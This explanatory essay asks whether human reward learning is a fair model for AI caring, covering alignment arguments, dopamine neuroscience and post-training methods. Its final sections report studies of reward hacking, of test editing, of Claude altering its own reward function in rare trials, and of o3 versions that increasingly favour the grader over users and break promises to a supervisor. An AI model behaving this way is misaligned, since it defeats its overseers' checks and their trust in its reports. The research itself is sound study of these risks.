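# Lifelong reward in brains and frozen weights in language models: are humans a misleading model for AI caring?

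## What difference between brains and language models does the argument turn on?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. It learns first by predicting what people have written and later from rewards for good answers. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people intend, want to know whether such a system will look after the interests of the people it affects. People easily confuse knowing what someone values with caring about it. Knowing means representing it correctly, such as realizing that a widow would hate to lose her husband's letters. Caring means being moved to act for it. A burglar may know what the letters mean to her as well as her daughter does, and use that knowledge to demand money.

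Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long held that an AI could know what people want without caring about it. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* reports his example of a superintelligent system that has the goal of making humans happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The system understands the protests and knows that its programmers now think the goal was a mistake, but it carries on because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers want.

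Since then, it has become ordinary for language models to understand what people value. Matthew Barnett observed in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4, then a leading model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what he intended, even when that differed from his literal words. He argued that people at MIRI had expected it to be hard both to write down a function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would and to get an AI to care about maximizing that function. He thought GPT-4 showed that the first task was easier than they had expected. He did not argue that GPT-4 cares, and by his summary, the MIRI side replied that getting an AI to care had always been the hard part. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, writes in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that training on human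 text gives models an early grasp of concepts such as honesty, but that a system could have the concept without the motive. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats humane behavior in training as weak evidence about how an AI will behave later.

The opposing argument starts from how engineers build networks. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the idea of an AI with a "goal slot" whose contents could be changed without changing the machinery that pursues goals. Engineers generally get better results from end-to-end training, which adjusts all of a network's connections together against one objective, than from joining separately trained modules. A goal slot would also be inefficient, because the machinery around it would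 have to keep information relevant to every goal it might receive. They think a network learns habits that different contexts trigger, and that people who speak of its goals are summarizing those habits.

Belrose and Pope think that even an explicit scoring component would not change this. They imagine a hospital planner that drafts many surgical plans and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. With enough drafts, they expect the planner to pick absurd plans that fool the classifier, such as constantly cleaning the operating room and never operating, but not to start blackmailing the hospital to avoid lawsuits.

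Belrose and Pope were arguing against the claim that training will probably produce schemers, AIs that fake good behavior in order to gain power later, but their view also applies to human values. If a model's goals are only a summary of its conduct, then a model that knows what people value and reliably acts on it has no separate goals that could be indifferent to those values. This depends on the model acting reliably, though. Belrose and Pope consider it an open question which of a network's habits will determine its behavior in unfamiliar situations, and there a model could know what people value without caring about it, even if no separate part of the model stores its goals.

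Those who believe in a gap between knowing and caring can answer from biology. Brains are densely connected networks too, yet people can understand others without caring about them. Steven Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that hunters and soldiers work out what their targets are thinking in order to kill them. Psychopathy and some brain injuries leave people able to tell what others feel but little moved by it.

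The objection to this answer is that brains contain something language models lack. Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two systems, as Adam Marblestone describes in the magazine Asterisk. The learning system, which includes the cortex, produces little useful output at first and gradually acquires a model of the world. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that evolution largely fixed, and it supplies the signals that mark events as good or bad. These signals are innate reward, and they accompany thought throughout a person's life. A language model in use has no such signals. People may be able to know without caring because their knowledge and their rewards come from different systems. If so, the human example is poor evidence about a network that has only one system.

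### The basic terms

A reward is a signal that marks an event as good or bad for a learner, such as the sweetness of a ripe peach or the sting of a burnt tongue. A reward function is the rule that turns events into rewards. Its output can depend on hunger, so the same slice of bread produces a strong reward before lunch and hardly any after it. A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or plan. For example, someone who has eaten well at a restaurant feels cheered just by booking a table there. A policy is the learned mapping from situations to actions, and a driver's habit of braking at red lights is a small part of one.

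The rest of the argument depends on the difference between the reward function and the value function, which is a learned estimate of reward. According to Byrnes, the brain uses this estimate when a person weighs a complicated plan, because the event that would produce the reward has not happened yet. The reward that follows then corrects the estimate for next time. A diner can therefore look forward to eating at a restaurant that has lost its good cook, until the disappointing food lowers the estimate.

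Weights are the adjustable connection strengths of a network, and training has its lasting effects by changing them. In pretraining, developers adjust a model's weights so that it predicts human-written text, such as the word "time" after "once upon a". In post-training, they adjust the weights further, often using rewards, until the text predictor works as an assistant or agent. For much of this work, developers use a reward model, a separate network trained on judgments of answers, to score the model's answers.

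Deployment is the period in which people use the model. At this stage, the recruit answers the phone and nobody marks the calls. The comparison fails here because the recruit keeps learning from the calls, while a deployed model's weights normally stay the same, so researchers call the model frozen. It can still adapt to what is in its current input, which they call in-context learning.

Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that a reward model approximates the preferences of adults, which differ from the drives they started with. The innate drive behind laughter, for example, involves hormone levels and signaling pathways in the hypothalamus, if his guess is right. It has little in common with an adult's sense of humor, which is the sort of thing a reward model picks up. Pope and Belrose come close to equating the reward model with innate reward when they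 write of AIs that "we are the innate reward system", a sentence Byrnes could not make sense of.

### The objection in four premises

Byrnes describes the contrast between brains and language models more exactly, in terms of learning. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he describes two learning processes that run throughout life. One updates a person's picture of the world, and the other uses reward to update their desires. For example, someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda learns a fact without gaining a new desire, while someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it does gain one.

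The same holds for facts about other people. Byrnes writes that an observer without social instincts who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns only that the man wants ice cream and that queuing is a way to get it. The observer joins the queue only if he already likes ice cream. Most people also have a social reaction to the man, which comes from their innate reward.

Byrnes points out that nothing in a language model's source code separates expecting the next word to be "a" from wanting it to be "a". He allows that training might produce such a distinction in some complicated and disputed form.

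1. Innate reward keeps shaping a person's values through life. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes estimates that one part of it, a response to other people's real or imagined approval, probably fires thousands of times a day, even in someone who is alone. This is a conjecture and nobody has counted. One reader, commenting on the essay, could not see how to work out what the theory predicts. Adult values that stayed put after the rewards behind them had changed or stopped would count against the premise. Byrnes himself mentions a mild case elsewhere: a person can harbor a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, and the brain does not necessarily overwrite it.

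2. No reward acts on a deployed model. Marblestone writes that no current AI learns fully continuously, and that a model's store of knowledge is fixed once training ends. A service that changed its weights in response to users' approval, while they were still using it, would be a counterexample. So would a signal inside the network that did the work of reward during a conversation. Ratings that a company collects now in order to train next year's model would not be one, since they act on a successor.

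3. What is rewarding a system now settles where its caring resides. If so, a person's caring lies partly in circuits that are active at this moment, and a frozen model has nothing equivalent. The evidence to look for is a system that goes on pursuing something flexibly after reward has stopped changing it. Game-playing programs are a candidate. Byrnes describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, as a maximizer. Winning a match after training teaches it nothing, and it still plays to win. His account of the brain raises a similar difficulty, because the value function that people consult when they choose a plan is itself something learned and stored.

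4. Humans are therefore a misleading template for AI caring. A critic could accept everything up to this point and still reject the conclusion, by showing that knowing and caring come apart in people for a reason that also applies to language models. Learned facts and learned motives might, for example, occupy different parts of a single network. Finding that arrangement in a frozen model, and showing that a change to the motives left the facts intact, would be strong evidence for the critic.

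If the argument succeeds, people can no longer be used as an example of an integrated network with a gap between knowing and caring. It does not show that language models have no such gap. Belrose and Pope's case about end-to-end training would have to establish that without evidence from neuroscience.

Byrnes supplies much of the material for the objection, but his essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) uses it to argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will probably be ruthless. In the essay, an imaginary optimist says that almost no mind anyone has met, human or language model, is ruthless. Byrnes replies that people are not ruthless because evolution gave them social instincts, and that language models are not ruthless because they imitate people. He sees no reason to expect the same of a future AI that gets its abilities from pursuing an objective. So the difference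 in reward that is supposed to weaken one pessimistic argument is also a premise in another. A commenter on the essay objects that reward already makes up a growing share of language models' training. That narrows the contrast with brains during training but does not change it in deployment.

### Three roles of reward

The word "reward" covers several things in this debate, and an argument can slide from one to another without anyone noticing.

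Reward can cause lasting learning. When a child touches a hot pan, the pain changes connections in her brain, probably by something like what computer scientists call temporal-difference learning, so she keeps her hand away next time. Reward also changes a language model's weights during post-training, but it stops doing so once the weights are frozen. Brains can suspend this kind of learning too, at least in part. Marblestone describes young songbirds whose dopamine neurons respond, during practice, to whether a note came closer to the song they learned from a tutor. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and it performs the song as it has learned it so far.

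Reward can also be the thing a person wants, as when an addict is after the high itself. Most people, most of the time, do not want reward in this sense. Byrnes points out that people deliberately avoid addictive drugs because they do not want to become addicted, although the drugs would produce a strong reward. *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* makes the point more generally, describing human values as failures of "inner alignment" to the human reward system. This means that reward trains people, but they end up wanting something else, such as their children's welfare. A system could therefore care about something without caring about reward, whether or not it was still receiving any.

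The remaining role is that of a signal during thought, which a person may feel. Byrnes gives the example of someone saving money to buy a car in three months. He argues that the saver usually gets something pleasant at once, from pride in the plan and from telling friends about it or imagining doing so, even though saving looks like an unpleasant task done for a later benefit. This signal helps keep the person saving today, apart from anything the person learns from it for the future. Such a signal need not be felt, since a program can score two draft plans and carry out the one with the higher score. It also need not come from innate reward, because a learned value function can supply the score.

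The premise that no reward acts on a deployed model is about teaching, and read that way it is close to true by definition for any model with frozen weights. The premise about where caring resides is about what moves a system to act, which depends on signals during thought. To connect the two, the objection must also assume that once the teaching stops, nothing left in the system could evaluate a plan and move it to act. The child who keeps away from the pan without another burn is a reason to doubt this. Frozen weights still take part in every computation the network performs, and those computations could include evaluating what to do next. Researchers have to examine a given language model to find out whether they do.

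## How does reward go on shaping a human brain?

The objection's first premise, that innate reward keeps shaping people's values through life, relies on a mechanism that begins with the innate signals from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. They release dopamine in other regions, including the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions. There the dopamine changes the strength of connections, many of which come from the cortex. Neuroscientists have good evidence for much of this, mostly from monkeys, rats and mice. They disagree about what the dopamine signal represents, and they know far less about how such a mechanism could produce an adult's loyalty to a friend.

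### Where the innate signals come from

The brainstem has some sensory systems of its own. In Asterisk, Marblestone describes one of them, the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system that detects movement, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing a scene. An infant's brain can therefore react to a face before the infant has learned what faces are. Researchers have also traced some innate signals to particular circuits in mice. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and lead a mouse to socialize more when reunited with others.

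In people, the evidence is mostly behavioral. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, reports general agreement that food, water, sexual partners and pain work as innate incentives. He adds that very young children in all the cultures studied seek closeness to adults and cooperate with them. This makes an innate social reward plausible, but we can't tell from it where in the brain that reward would be. Innate responses are also not fixed, since repeated drug use or chronic pain can greatly change how a person responds.

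### Prediction errors and a toy learner

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared recordings of single dopamine neurons in monkeys with a learning rule from computer science. In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due. The neurons were responding more to new information about juice than to the juice itself.

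The temporal-difference rule produces the same pattern:

error = reward + discounted next value − current value

The values are estimates of future reward, and the discount makes later rewards count for less. Because the rule includes the next value, a learner can improve its estimates before any reward arrives. If its prospects have just improved, the error is already positive. The learner then adjusts its old estimate by a fraction of the error, and that fraction is the learning rate.

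Suppose a cue always comes before a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and there is no discount. The trial ends with the reward, so the next value is zero. On the first trial the learner expects nothing, the error is 1, and the value of the cue rises to 0.1. On the second trial the error is 0.9, and the value rises to 0.19. If the reward stops after 20 trials, the cue loses a tenth of its remaining value on each trial without a reward.

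| After trial | Reward on this trial | Value of the cue, learning rate 0.1 throughout | Value of the cue, learning rate zero after trial 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 21 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.88 |

After 20 trials, the learner's errors are much like the responses of the monkeys' neurons. The learner cannot predict when the cue will come, so its value estimate just before the cue is about zero, and the cue produces an error of 0.88. The reward then produces an error of 0.12. If no reward comes, the error is −0.88.

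With the learning rate at zero, a missing reward still produces that error of −0.88, but the error has no effect. Offered a choice between the cue and something worth 0.5, this learner would keep picking the cue indefinitely, while the ordinary learner would switch after six missing rewards. Both choose by consulting a stored value, so a learner needs continued teaching to change its preference, but not to have one.

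Recordings alone cannot show that dopamine causes learning. An effect called blocking provides better evidence. Once a rat has learned that a light means food, it learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, presumably because the food is no longer a surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Steinberg and colleagues found that artificially stimulating rats' dopamine neurons was enough to undo the blocking. According to the review, other laboratories have found the prediction-error pattern many times, with different tasks, species and recording methods, including in measurements from the human striatum.

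### How dopamine changes connections

Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, describes dopamine as a global signal that reaches both the striatum and the frontal cortex. Because the signal is so widespread, the brain needs some way to change mainly the connections involved in the reward. Timing seems to be part of the answer. Yagishita and colleagues (2014), in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, used light to control dopamine and glutamate inputs to cells in the striatum. Glutamate is the transmitter that cells in the cortex use to excite other cells. Dendritic spines are the small outgrowths on which a cell receives such inputs, and larger spines indicate stronger connections. Dopamine enlarged the spines only when it came 0.3 to 2 seconds after the glutamate.

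*Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* explains that the glutamate stimulation lasted about a second and that Yagishita and colleagues counted the delay from its start. The connection therefore stays sensitive to dopamine for only about a second after the stimulation ends. The experimenters released the glutamate directly onto the spines, so their result does not show that the relevant inputs come from the cortex. Some inputs to this region come from the amygdala.

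Most human projects last far longer than two seconds. With learned values, the temporal-difference rule can still work over long delays, because an improvement in expected future reward produces a prediction error at once. Byrnes doubts that this is enough. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he considers an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor in 15 years. The student has never been a doctor, so no past reward for being one can explain the choice. Byrnes thinks the motive, as with the person saving for a car, is almost always an immediate reward from pride in the plan.

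### Rival accounts of dopamine

Several groups agree that dopamine matters for learning but don't think it signals errors in predicting reward. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals learn mainly by working out, after something good happens, what tends to come before it. In their account, dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning.

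They ran eleven tests in mice for which the two accounts lead to different predictions. In one, mice with no experience of laboratory tasks received drops of sucrose at random times, on average every 12 seconds. A prediction error should be largest for the first drops and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect more, but the dopamine response grew in every animal. In another test, mice stopped licking at a cue that no longer brought sucrose, but the cue still triggered dopamine release.

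If Jeong and colleagues are right, the toy learner misrepresents what happens when rewards stop, because the stored association does not weaken with each missing reward. But reward would still teach the animal, because it revises the association whenever a reward arrives. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues report that withholding the reward left mice's memory of the association intact, while giving rewards without the cue erased it. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons at the moment of reward, the memory survived.

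Others defend the forward-looking account. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) weakened the relation between a cue and a reward in mice and measured dopamine in the ventral striatum. They conclude that how well the cue predicts the reward explains both the dopamine and the behavior. Jeong and colleagues had conceded in 2022 that they could not rule out every version of temporal-difference learning, because theorists can make different assumptions about how an animal divides a task into situations.

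*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) proposes another role for dopamine, which is to set how fast an animal learns. In the study, thirsty mice learned to collect sweetened water that came shortly after a tone. Models that directly adjusted behavior matched the mice's learning better than a comparable model that first estimated value. In the paper's model, an error in performance determines the direction of each change and dopamine determines its size. A version in which dopamine carried the error performed significantly worse. If this is right, dopamine is closer to the learning rate in the toy example than to the error. Reward would still drive learning, but part of what it produces would be a policy, which is also what post-training produces in a language model.

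In *Mesolimbic dopamine encodes reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, Mah, Golden and Constantinople report results that are hard to reconcile with this. They used the fact that rats learn faster when conditions are changeable, and conclude that dopamine reflects the prediction error whatever the learning rate.

A fixed learning rate is a simplification. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught two groups of mice that a tone signaled sucrose. The mice needed 94 trials on average when trials were a minute apart and 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart. The total time to learn was about the same, so when rewards came ten times as often, the mice learned about a tenth as much from each one.

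Dopamine seems to take part both in learning what the world is like and in learning what to want, which Byrnes treats as separate kinds of learning. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine while animals learned that one neutral cue goes with another, before either cue had anything to do with reward. Dopamine reflected errors in these predictions at the same sites that later showed ordinary reward errors. Byrnes's division could still be real if dopamine has different effects on different connections, but the dopamine signal alone isn't enough to tell the two kinds of learning apart.

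Some of the other findings that don't fit the standard rule may only require a repair to it. For instance, dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the standard rule gives no prediction error there. *A new dual-process theory solves the mystery of dopamine ramps* (Petrova, 2026) describes a model that explains the climb by combining two kinds of learning. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference account significantly or to abandon it.

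These disputes are not about whether animals learn from reward. Such learning does not even seem to require a reward from an experimenter. In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) found that reinforcement shapes what mice do spontaneously. The conditioning experiments, however, follow animals that are learning a new task over days or weeks. They support the claim that a brain keeps acquiring new preferences from reward, but they are much weaker evidence that reward still acts on values a person has held for decades.

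### Bodily state and learned rewards

The reward in the toy example was always 1, but how much food is worth to an animal depends on how hungry it is. Rigoli counts Keramati and Gutkin (2014) among the theorists who assume that evolution made things such as food rewarding when the body is in the appropriate state. The value an animal has learned to place on food doesn't always change as soon as its hunger does. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let some of them eat their fill. While the lever delivered nothing, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. Once it delivered food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. They had eaten this food only while hungry, so they had to taste it while full to learn that it was now worth little to them.

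Changes in the rats' bodies had altered how rewarding the food was, but its stored value changed only after the rats ate it again. The reward signal can change faster. Dudhabhate and Costa cite evidence that when a particular reward loses its value to an animal, the dopamine response to it falls immediately.

Learned goals may also become rewards in their own right. Rats will press a lever just to see a visual cue that used to come before sugar water. In 2005, Parkinson and colleagues tested whether rats want the cue itself or are hoping for the sugar. After the rats had learned what the cue meant, the researchers paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats sick. The rats still pressed for the cue, and Rigoli concludes that they had come to value it for its own sake.

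He acknowledges the objection that a reward function by definition contains no learned values. The label makes little difference to temporal-difference learning, because a learned value can drive further learning whether or not it counts as a reward. If a tone regularly comes before the cue, the cue's arrival produces a positive error and the tone gains value, even without sugar. In a 1980 experiment of this kind by Rescorla, rats stopped responding to the cue that had come before food once the food had lost its value. They still responded to a tone that had only ever come before the cue.

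An acquired reward loses its value if an animal encounters it often enough without the innate reward that gave it that value. We don't know whether something as abstract as respect for tradition can begin as an acquired reward. Rigoli imagines someone who wins approval for attending religious services and wearing traditional clothes, and who eventually values tradition itself, but he calls this explanation speculative.

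### Can innate reward respond to thoughts?

Byrnes explains such values differently. He thinks some innate reward depends on what a person is thinking, as well as what is happening around them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he calls such reward functions "non-behaviorist" and gives curiosity as an example.

The genome cannot specify which neurons will come to represent an admired colleague, so it is not obvious how an innate circuit could respond to the thought of that colleague's disappointment. As Marblestone explains it, Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits called Thought Assessors, mainly in and around the striatum. Each learns to predict one innate reaction, such as crying or getting goosebumps, from whatever the person is thinking. A baby laughs when someone tickles it. Over the years, the assessor for laughter learns to respond to more and more abstract situations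 that combine a little danger with basic safety, until a remark at dinner can make the person laugh.

Byrnes's main social example is Approval Reward, which he hypothesizes comes from small groups of cells in the hypothalamus. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Each feels good if the other seems pleased and bad if the other seems upset. The reward then extends to imagining what an absent person would think. Someone who hands back extra change in an empty shop may get a small reward from the thought of a friend's respect.

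Byrnes suggests that the response to an imagined friend doesn't fade, even though the friend never actually smiles, because the brain trains its detector of other people only when the senses pick up a real face or voice. The rest of the time, the detector's learning rate is zero, but it still responds to thoughts about people. In this respect it resembles the toy learner with its learning rate at zero. If Byrnes is right, people care about each other partly because of a component that goes for long stretches without learning and still affects what they do.

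Byrnes also thinks that rewarding thoughts produces different desires from rewarding conduct. Suppose a robot's owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices the robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to end up wanting the owner to notice it following rules, which leaves it free to break them when unobserved. People cannot hide their thoughts from their own reward circuits, so they come to take pride in following rules even when they are alone. They can also get this reward for having a desire that their friends would admire, which affects how willing they are to let their values change.

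There is little direct evidence for any of this. The mouse experiments show that the hypothalamus takes part in social behavior. Songbird studies come closer to direct evidence, because the birds' dopamine signals during practice depend partly on a memory of the tutor's song, but the bird has also actually sung the note and heard it. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, thinks its details are far from validated and that testing them would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

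A simpler possible explanation is that only real approval is innately rewarding, and imagined approval has a learned value, like the cue that came before sugar water. Under either explanation, a person would feel proud when alone. But a learned value should fade if real approval never follows, whereas Byrnes's detector would keep the pride going.

Byrnes estimates that Approval Reward fires thousands of times a day, but how much a person learns from it may also depend on how far apart the rewards are. The mice that Burke and colleagues trained learned less from each reward when rewards came close together. Nobody knows whether the same is true of people and approval. If it is, a person might learn no more from thousands of small rewards a day than from a few widely spaced ones.

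## What does reward do to a language model, and what is left of it after training?

No part of a language model corresponds to the hypothalamus. A separate program computes the model's rewards, and the numbers do not appear in the text the model reads. Reward can therefore affect the model only through the changes training makes to its weights.

Post-training combines several methods, which *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) sorts into supervised finetuning, preference finetuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. Preference finetuning uses judgments of which of two answers is better. Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks the answer, for instance by running the code the model wrote.

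### From judgments to scores

To build a reward model, developers show people or another language model two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a network to give each answer a score, on the assumption that the chance of answer a beating answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. If people prefer a in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting scores put it about one point ahead.

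Adding ten points to every score would leave these predictions unchanged, so a reward model's scores have no zero point separating good from bad. The model can only rank the answers to a prompt, whereas a burn hurts a child even if she has nothing to compare it with. Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, and some of that model's biases may affect the scores.

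An automatic checker needs no judgments. It might give 1 for a correct sum and 0 for a wrong one, whatever else the answer contains.

### One training step

The simplest policy-gradient rule is:

change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of the answer's log probability

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log probability of an answer fastest. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, and a single adjustable number z sets the probability p of the first one through the logistic function. If z starts at 0, p is 0.5, and the gradient of log p, which is 1 − p, is also 0.5. If the model gives the first answer and earns a reward of 1, and the step size is 1, z rises to 0.5 and p to 0.62. A second reward for the same answer would raise p to 0.71.

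If the reward disappears after the first step, the weights stop changing, and p stays at 0.62 however often the model gives that answer. The simple policy-gradient rule doesn't compare the reward with a prediction, so a missing reward doesn't lower p the way it lowered the toy learner's estimate of the reward after a cue.

Methods in actual use do compare each reward with a baseline. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes a step of one such method, GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and the update depends on how each answer's reward compares with the others. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. If the checker breaks and gives all four a zero, none is better than average and the rewards change nothing. So even while training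 continues, a habit does not fade just because its rewards have stopped, but only if some other answer earns a higher reward.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, since a model trained on the score alone may learn to give strange answers that the reward model overrates. Under the usual penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the two-answer example, a β of 1 would bring p to 0.73, and a β of 0.1 would bring it above 0.999. If the reward stopped and training continued with the penalty alone, p would drift back toward 0.5, undoing what the model had learned. Neither the reward nor the penalty acts on the model in deployment, unless the developer continues training it on live use.

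### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, starts from the same formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward. An answer's reward must equal β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. When this goes into the comparison formula, the constant cancels:

P(a beats b) = logistic(β × [log(new P(a)/old P(a)) − log(new P(b)/old P(b))])

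Developers can then adjust the language model until this formula fits the judgments they have collected. They need no separate reward model, and the language model does not have to write new answers for scoring.

In theory, direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same policy as training with a reward model and a penalty for drifting from the original model. A model could therefore acquire the same preferences without ever receiving a reward signal. Someone who has both the old and the new weights can work out which rewards would explain the change. For example, if β, the weight on the penalty, is 1 and the probability of one of two possible answers rises from 0.5 to 0.62, the rewards for the two answers differ by about 0.5. In the brain, by contrast, the circuits that produced the reward are normally still there after learning.

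### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues from the way policy gradients work that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and does not automatically make an agent want reward. In his example, a person goes out for pizza with friends. The taste produces a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If none of those thoughts was about reward, this doesn't strengthen a desire for reward.

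Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. He imagines training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. A clever robot might work out that if it pressed the button, it would want to press it more. But it has learned to care about trash, and it would stop putting trash away if it became obsessed with the button, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

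Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that mainly want it.

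Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but Turner points out that they assume very thorough exploration. If they applied to people, someone who had never tried cocaine would end up crossing the world to get it.

Parts of the essay support its critics. Turner accepts that people care somewhat about reward, and he suspects that most would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. By his own definition, that preference leans toward reward optimization, though he says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's prediction errors. He also warned that he had not analyzed what happens when a pretrained language model goes into reinforcement learning.

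People come to value their friends long before they hear of dopamine, but a language model is trained on text about reward functions and graders before it receives its first reward. It can therefore already produce a thought such as "what will the grader check?", and training can strengthen that thought if it leads to more reward. Turner has since conceded this and now considers direct reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

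He argues that reward hacking does not refute his claim, because the term covers two kinds of behavior. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test results into its code. In reward optimization, a model tries to increase reward for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function. He says most observed cases are specification gaming, which his essay was not about. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead Claude gradually toward altering its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

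The reply is fair to what the essay claimed, but it leaves open whether a model might choose actions because it expects them to score well, without tampering with how the score is computed. Turner counts this as reward optimization too, and he wrote that nobody had experimental data on it or a reliable way to test for it. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

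### When models side with their graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for reward-seeking, which means that what a model does depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Meinke, who supervised the work, distinguishes this from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). A boat-racing program that scored points by going in circles was hacking its reward, though it had no concept of reward. A language model seeks reward without hacking it when it decides not to cheat because a grader would probably notice.

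A model that tries to please the grader and a model that tries to do what its developers intend will behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, and finetuned two copies of a model on different sets to change what they believed. In one set, the grader preferred one harmless coding style and users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. If each copy then tended to write code in the style its documents said the grader preferred, the model was favoring the grader's preference over the users'.

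The researchers needed the grader's and users' preferences to conflict because, in earlier trials, models that learned one party's preference often inferred that others shared it. They checked the method on three models they had trained, each to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four test sets.

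They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others. The balance between two parties changed comparatively little when neither was the grader.

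Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing the task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broken promises when the documents had the grader rewarding completion | Broken promises when they had it rewarding honesty |
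|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It also grew in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks, which the models learned to pass by editing the tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention the tricks these models had learned, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain the change.

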